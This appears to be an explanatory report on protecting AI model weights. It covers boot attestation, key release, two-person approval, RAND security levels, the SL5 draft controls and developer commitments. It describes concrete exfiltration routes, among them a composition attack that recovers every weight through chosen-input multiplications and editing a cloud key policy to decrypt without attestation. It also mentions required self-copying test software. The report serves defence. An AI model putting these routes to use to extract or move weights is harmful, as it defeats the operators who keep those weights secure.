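Suppose the key 1011 is split into two shares, and one person holds 0110 while the other holds 1101. Neither person can learn anything about the key from their own share, because for every possible key, some second share would produce it. An administrator who takes over the approval software still can't decrypt the weights without both shares.

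How much the approval rule helps depends on who chooses the approver and how carefully that person checks. Suppose 100 people can approve requests and two of them are thieves working together. If the requester can choose the approver, the two always succeed. If the system chooses at random from the other 99, it has about a 1% chance of picking the accomplice. But if honest approvers accept half of all improper requests because they are busy, the thieves' chance of success rises to about 51%, almost all of it due to careless approval rather than collusion.

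An operator can measure this by submitting improper requests and counting how many the approvers reject. It can also compare the approval and decryption logs to look for access that nobody approved, particularly through emergency procedures.

Two-person authorisation has to be enforced somewhere other than the node that holds the weights. If a key broker requires two approvals before releasing a key, root access on the serving node doesn't override that requirement. A boot quote from the broker helps show that it started with the software that enforces the rule. But once the weights are in a node's memory, an intruder there doesn't need approval to read them. The control mainly stops a single insider, or someone using a stolen account, from getting a key released.

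### Approved operations that leak weights in combination

Even a short list of approved operations can be enough to extract the weights. Consider an accelerator that decrypts the weights internally and never returns them, attached to a host that an attacker controls. The attacker can't read the accelerator's memory or run unsigned code on it, but can request approved operations, one of which multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers. Language models do this constantly. In a toy example, the table is

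| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose a table of weights has the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7). Multiplying it by the list (1, 0) gives (3, 2), the first column, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (5, 7), the second. Two approved operations with well-chosen inputs therefore reveal every weight. A table with 10,000 columns would need 10,000 multiplications, which is little work for an accelerator.

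This leak doesn't happen in normal use, because each multiplication takes its input from the previous step and passes its result straight to the next. It happens only when the host can choose the inputs to a single step and see its results. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent it.

One possible defence is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another is for developers to fuse many operations into one program that takes in a user's request and returns only the final output, so that the host never handles the intermediate values. Fusing doesn't require help from the chip's manufacturer, but it makes the software more complex, and someone has to verify that the fused programs don't leak data individually or together. It is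 not yet clear whether either method is practical for training, or for research that requires access to the intermediate values.

A convincing test would give the testers full control of the host and let them request approved operations in any order, with any inputs. They would then try to reconstruct known dummy weights from the results. If the defence is in the accelerator's firmware, the accelerator's own attestation report can confirm that it started with the firmware version that passed the test. The host's boot quote adds little, because the test already assumes a hostile host. If the defence fails, the attacker will have the weights on the host but will still have to send them out through the egress limit.

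## How weight-security frameworks use boot attestation

Several organisations have published frameworks that combine boot checks, key release, hardware isolation and limits on outbound data to protect model weights. The detailed frameworks include boot attestation as one measure among many, and none uses it as proof that the weights are secure. Developers' public commitments and vendors' claims are shorter and leave out more.

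### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can probably stop, and lists the minimum measures for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and national-security officials.

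| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Measures closest to boot attestation | Some of the other measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hardware root of trust, such as a TPM | Access control, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None added | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Frequent comparison of software with a trusted copy | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
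| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, automatic checks on devices before they join the network | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Formal verification of key hardware | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

None of the lists includes a clean boot quote as a separate measure. The TPM appears at SL1, where RAND requires only that devices with sensitive access have a hardware root of trust. RAND considers SL1 reliable against only the most trivial attackers.

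At SL3, the operator keeps a read-only "gold image" of all the software that matters to the weights' security, and frequently compares the software in use with it. These comparisons give better evidence for P4 (persistence) than a boot quote, because they cover the software now on the machine. A mismatch may mean a breach or a mistake, and RAND wants the operator to correct it either way.

A security level describes an outcome, which is that certain attackers fail. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, such as a second, less secure copy of the weights. An operator could have clean attestation quotes from every server while a researcher keeps a copy on a laptop. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that weights were still sometimes on researchers' laptops, which the measures for SL2 and above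 forbid.

RAND's definition of an independent layer also limits what anyone can conclude from attestation. A defence counts as one only if it should hold even when every other layer has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the system's security. For illustration, if each of four independent layers has a 10% chance of failing, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if the same kernel flaw causes every failure, they fail together 10% of the time. A boot check, a log of opened files and an access rule that all rely on the same kernel therefore don't count as three independent layers.

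Another layer at SL4 is a hardware limit on outbound data. RAND suggests, as an example, allowing no more than 5% of the size of the weights to leave in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or an average of about 13 kbit/s. The busy serving node in the earlier example sends out 25 times as much in ordinary text, so it could not operate under such a limit. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

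### Conditions on confidential computing

RAND's framework first includes confidential computing at SL4. The experts agreed overwhelmingly on its importance, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. RAND also sets conditions on its use, because a TEE can run a program that leaks the weights as easily as one that protects them.

| Condition | Premise it supports | What an attestation report can show |
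| --- | --- | --- |
| The TEE has protection against physical attacks | P6 | The processor type and settings, but not whether someone has opened the server |
| A key generated in the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights | P5 and P6 | Which program handles the key, but not whether a copy exists elsewhere |
| The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code, which outputs nothing but the model's responses | P3 and P5 | Which code started, but not how good the audit was |

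GPUs could not meet the condition on physical attacks when RAND published its report, which notes that confidential computing on GPUs did not include protection against them. The 2026 draft standard for SL5 lists the same gap. Posting guards around the building does not meet the condition, because it applies to the TEE itself.

The condition on keys is stricter than ordinary key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service that holds the key. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, which can check attestation documents automatically. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, edit the key policy to allow decryption without attestation, and decrypt the weights. Every serving node could still pass its boot check, because the attacker never accesses the nodes.

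The owner could instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the risk of an attacker editing the policy in the cloud account, but the owner must then secure the connection to the cloud and write code that verifies attestation documents correctly. The last option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is difficult because some TEEs have no storage that survives a restart. The service might have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory, in which case a crash could destroy the only copy.

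To meet the condition on code, a person has to read the program, decide that it can't leak the weights, and sign that exact version.

### The SL5 draft standard, control by control

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft as a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Of its roughly forty controls, only IA-3 and SI-7(9) deal mainly with boot measurements. The next table lists those two and the most important controls that support them.

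| Control | Requirement | Premise it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IA-3 | AI accelerators prove their identity and firmware to remote parties | P1 and P2 |
| SI-7(9) | Hardware checks each accelerator's boot and stores the measurements | P2 |
| SI-7(10) | Accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | P2 |
| SI-7(15) | Accelerators run only signed code, and the operator verifies attestation continuously | P4 and P5 |
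| SC-49 | Accelerators block the host from sensitive memory | P6 |
| SC-7(10) | Hardware limits the data leaving the network | None, but it limits the loss if a premise fails |

Under IA-3, an accelerator signs its boot measurements with a key that its hardware protects, so a remote party can check them without trusting the host. According to Thiergart and colleagues, this check lets a sender confirm that the recipient is a legitimate accelerator running authorised firmware before sending it sensitive data. It does not establish that the data will stay secret afterwards. Accelerators must also authenticate one another before they exchange data, which matters when a model spans dozens of them.

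SI-7(9) requires the accelerator to make and store the measurements that IA-3 reports. For CPUs and other components, the draft relies on existing government rules about boot integrity. An operator that applied only the new controls would therefore know how its accelerators had started, but not how its hosts had.

SI-7(10) gives the best reason to care about the boot process. Firmware implements the accelerator's other protections, so an attacker who can change it can switch off memory isolation, encryption and attestation. The boot is worth checking because everything that follows depends on it, even though a sound boot proves little alone.

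SI-7(15) extends the signature check from firmware to every program on the accelerator, including the small programs that perform individual calculations. It also requires the operator to prevent approved operations from being combined in ways that leak weights, so a valid signature alone does not satisfy the control.

The draft's only sentence on continuous attestation requires continuous verification with a log that reveals tampering. It doesn't specify an interval or what new evidence the accelerator must provide. An operator could meet the wording by requesting the same boot quote every minute, which would provide almost no evidence for P4. A later version should require evidence about the running software.

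**Isolation from the host.** Under SC-49, the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and even someone with full privileges on the host cannot override this. The main concern for P2 to P4 is then the accelerator's own code, as in the design where only the accelerator decrypts the weights. A related control, SC-8(1), requires the accelerator to remove the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting data there, and to finish re-encrypting the data before restoring access.

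Under SR-5(2), Thiergart and colleagues have the buyer test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, rather than trust an accelerator's own report that its security features are on. Testers check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Another control covers tampering during manufacture, since a hardware backdoor could bypass every other protection. A chip with such a backdoor might still sign a genuine boot report.

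In the draft, SC-7(10) requires a hardware cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave, which must hold even if other defences fail. The cap would add little if a clean attestation already established that the weights were safe.

### Gaps in current accelerators

Existing chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a TEE on the CPU, whereas SC-49 requires the accelerator to control it. They also list the lack of protection against physical and composition attacks as a shortfall.

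A Blackwell server could therefore send genuine, clean reports from both its CPU and its GPUs and still fail SC-49. The reports would correctly identify the approved hardware, but that hardware doesn't meet the standard.

Software updates can't close most of these gaps, because manufacturers must build the features into the chip before finalising its design. The draft advises AI developers to approach chip makers early, and leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Attestation also needs work, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for government-funded research on confidential computing and remote code attestation for AI systems. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes research projects for trainees, including hardware and software attestation and work on the next version of the standard.

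### What the leading developers have committed to

A developer could promise to use attestation, or promise to reach a security level and choose its own methods. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that model weight security is a common element. But the policies differ in how specific they are.

Anthropic's policy used to require specific safeguards at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and on risk reports, with rules for redaction and outside review. Outsiders therefore have to look for evidence about security in the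 risk reports, which Anthropic partly redacts.

Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs describes attested key release, but doesn't commit the company to using it.

Nevo criticised version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it committed the company to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that could make biological or chemical attacks much more likely. On that reading, the framework includes boot attestation neither as evidence of security nor as a planned measure. OpenAI may still use attestation, but it would have made no public commitment to do so.

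Google DeepMind made a more specific commitment. Nevo reports that under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company planned to raise security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.0. SL2 would require devices with a root of trust, but not the gold-image comparison of SL3 or the confidential computing of SL4, so a company could meet SL2 without requesting a boot quote from a server.

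Developers don't publish the security levels they have reached. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while other laboratories were still much lower. This was one informed person's estimate, and by December 2026 it was eighteen months old.

If the estimate was right, most laboratories had yet to adopt confidential computing in mid-2025. Such a laboratory could already have had clean boot quotes from all its servers, but to reach SL3 it would still have needed to restrict employees' access to the weights, run an insider-threat programme and hire an elite outside team to attack its systems. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and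 that the industry will probably not get there before AI can automate much of AI research.

### What vendors claim

AWS's security documentation has a page called "No AWS operator access" about the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath AWS's virtual servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that AWS designed the system to prevent any access by its own operators and includes this guarantee in its service terms. They add that a third party has verified the controls, which outsiders would otherwise find hard to check.

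This is strong support for one part of P6 (isolation), because it concerns people who would otherwise be well placed to read a customer's memory. But it leaves other premises to the customer:

- P3 (soundness), because an attacker may exploit a flaw in the customer's serving program;
- P4 (persistence), because an intruder may install new software on the customer's virtual server;
- P5 (authorised use), because the customer's own administrators may copy the weights or change the key policy.

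A customer who reads "no operator access" as "no unauthorised access" has added all three premises without evidence.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, makes a broader claim by defining confidential computing as "the protection of data in use" by means of an attested, hardware-based TEE. Its threat model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic also quote, has the more modest goal of keeping an attack by whoever controls the machine from being "economically or logically viable". Without that context, a reader could easily take the definition to mean that data in an attested TEE is protected from everyone.

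Whether an attack is economically viable depends on the value of the data. P6 may therefore hold for a company's payroll records but fail for model weights on the same server, because the weights are worth far more than the equipment needed for an attack like TEE.fail. The definition also does not support P3 or P5, because a TEE protects data from outsiders but not from the program running inside it.

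The consortium's more careful, detailed guidance (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2025) requires operators to count any accelerator that handles decrypted data as part of the trusted system, and to send such data only to accelerators that have a TEE and pass attestation. It also requires evidence that nobody has tampered with the software's build tools. These rules address P2 (coverage), which checking only the host's boot process would not.

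Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that an attestation document, which contains measurements of the boot process and the program, is used for "validating the running workload". That description is too broad, because the measurements identify only what the node loaded. However, the paper's list of risks covers most of the premises missing from this claim.

| Risk in the white paper | Premise that fails |
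| --- | --- |
| Someone steals the signing key and forges attestation documents | P1 |
| An attacker tampers with hardware before it reaches the data centre | P2 |
| A bug in the program lets an attacker run code in the TEE | P3 and P4 |
| The TEE can contact more outside services than it needs | P5 |
| An attacker with physical access reads the memory | P6 |

### Attestation as a compliance requirement

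A regulator or customer may still want a simple rule, such as "every node that holds weights must pass boot attestation". Such a rule lets a verifier check thousands of nodes automatically, with a yes or no for each and the same test at every site. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), an annex to its draft framework for continuous attestation, is meant to help organisations use attestation results as "machine-verifiable compliance evidence".

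The alternative is often for an auditor to inspect a sample of nodes. Suppose 50 of an operator's 10,000 nodes run an unapproved kernel. An auditor who picks 100 nodes at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 50. A verifier that checks every node should find all of them if P1 and P2 hold.

Specific rules also make companies easier to compare. RAND points out that organisations that set their own requirements can have wildly different ideas of good security. That is tolerable when only the company bears the loss, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm many other people.

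A simple rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose two operators each have 10,000 nodes running a kernel with the Copy Fail flaw. Operator A leaves the kernel on its approved list and does nothing. Operator B removes the kernel from its own list at once and restarts 5% of its nodes each day with a fixed version. The table compares the two after ten days.

| | Nodes that pass attestation | Nodes with the flawed kernel |
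| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator A | 100% | 100% |
| Operator B | 50% | 50% |

Operator A satisfies the rule perfectly but is in much more danger. An operator can also raise its pass rate by measuring fewer components or by moving a copy of the weights to a machine the rule doesn't cover. In each case, staff would be working to improve the pass rate instead of protecting the weights.

RAND warns in its report that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs, and describes its own levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". MITRE likewise says that its annex is not a certification and that adopting its framework does not fully satisfy any compliance standard. Organisations also have to meet requirements that attestation can't check, including procedural ones.

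The danger is a reason to write better rules, and dropping attestation would lose its advantages. A better rule would keep the automatic check but require the operator to supply other evidence with it:

1. The approved list, with the date on which the operator added each version and a deadline for removing versions with serious flaws.
2. A list of components that can reach the weights but don't appear in the measurements.
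3. A record of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies on machines that don't attest.
4. Evidence about the software now running, collected since the last boot.
5. The results of recent attempts to steal dummy weights.

Operator A would fail under the removal deadline, while Operator B could show steady progress towards meeting it. If an operator had narrowed its measurements to improve its score, the list of unmeasured components would show this.

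The attempted thefts matter most because they test the security goal directly. At SL4, RAND requires software inside the protected system that continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. People also try to get information out, starting from the server that holds the weights. If either kind of attempt succeeds, the operator has a problem to fix, even if every node passed its boot checks.

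Someone outside the company should review this evidence. For physical facilities, the SL5 draft lets a company's chief security officer or site manager certify compliance. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Attestation can make outside review easier because an independent verifier can check the signatures without relying on the company's word. But if the company alone decides which software is approved, the verifier can confirm only that the nodes match the company's list.
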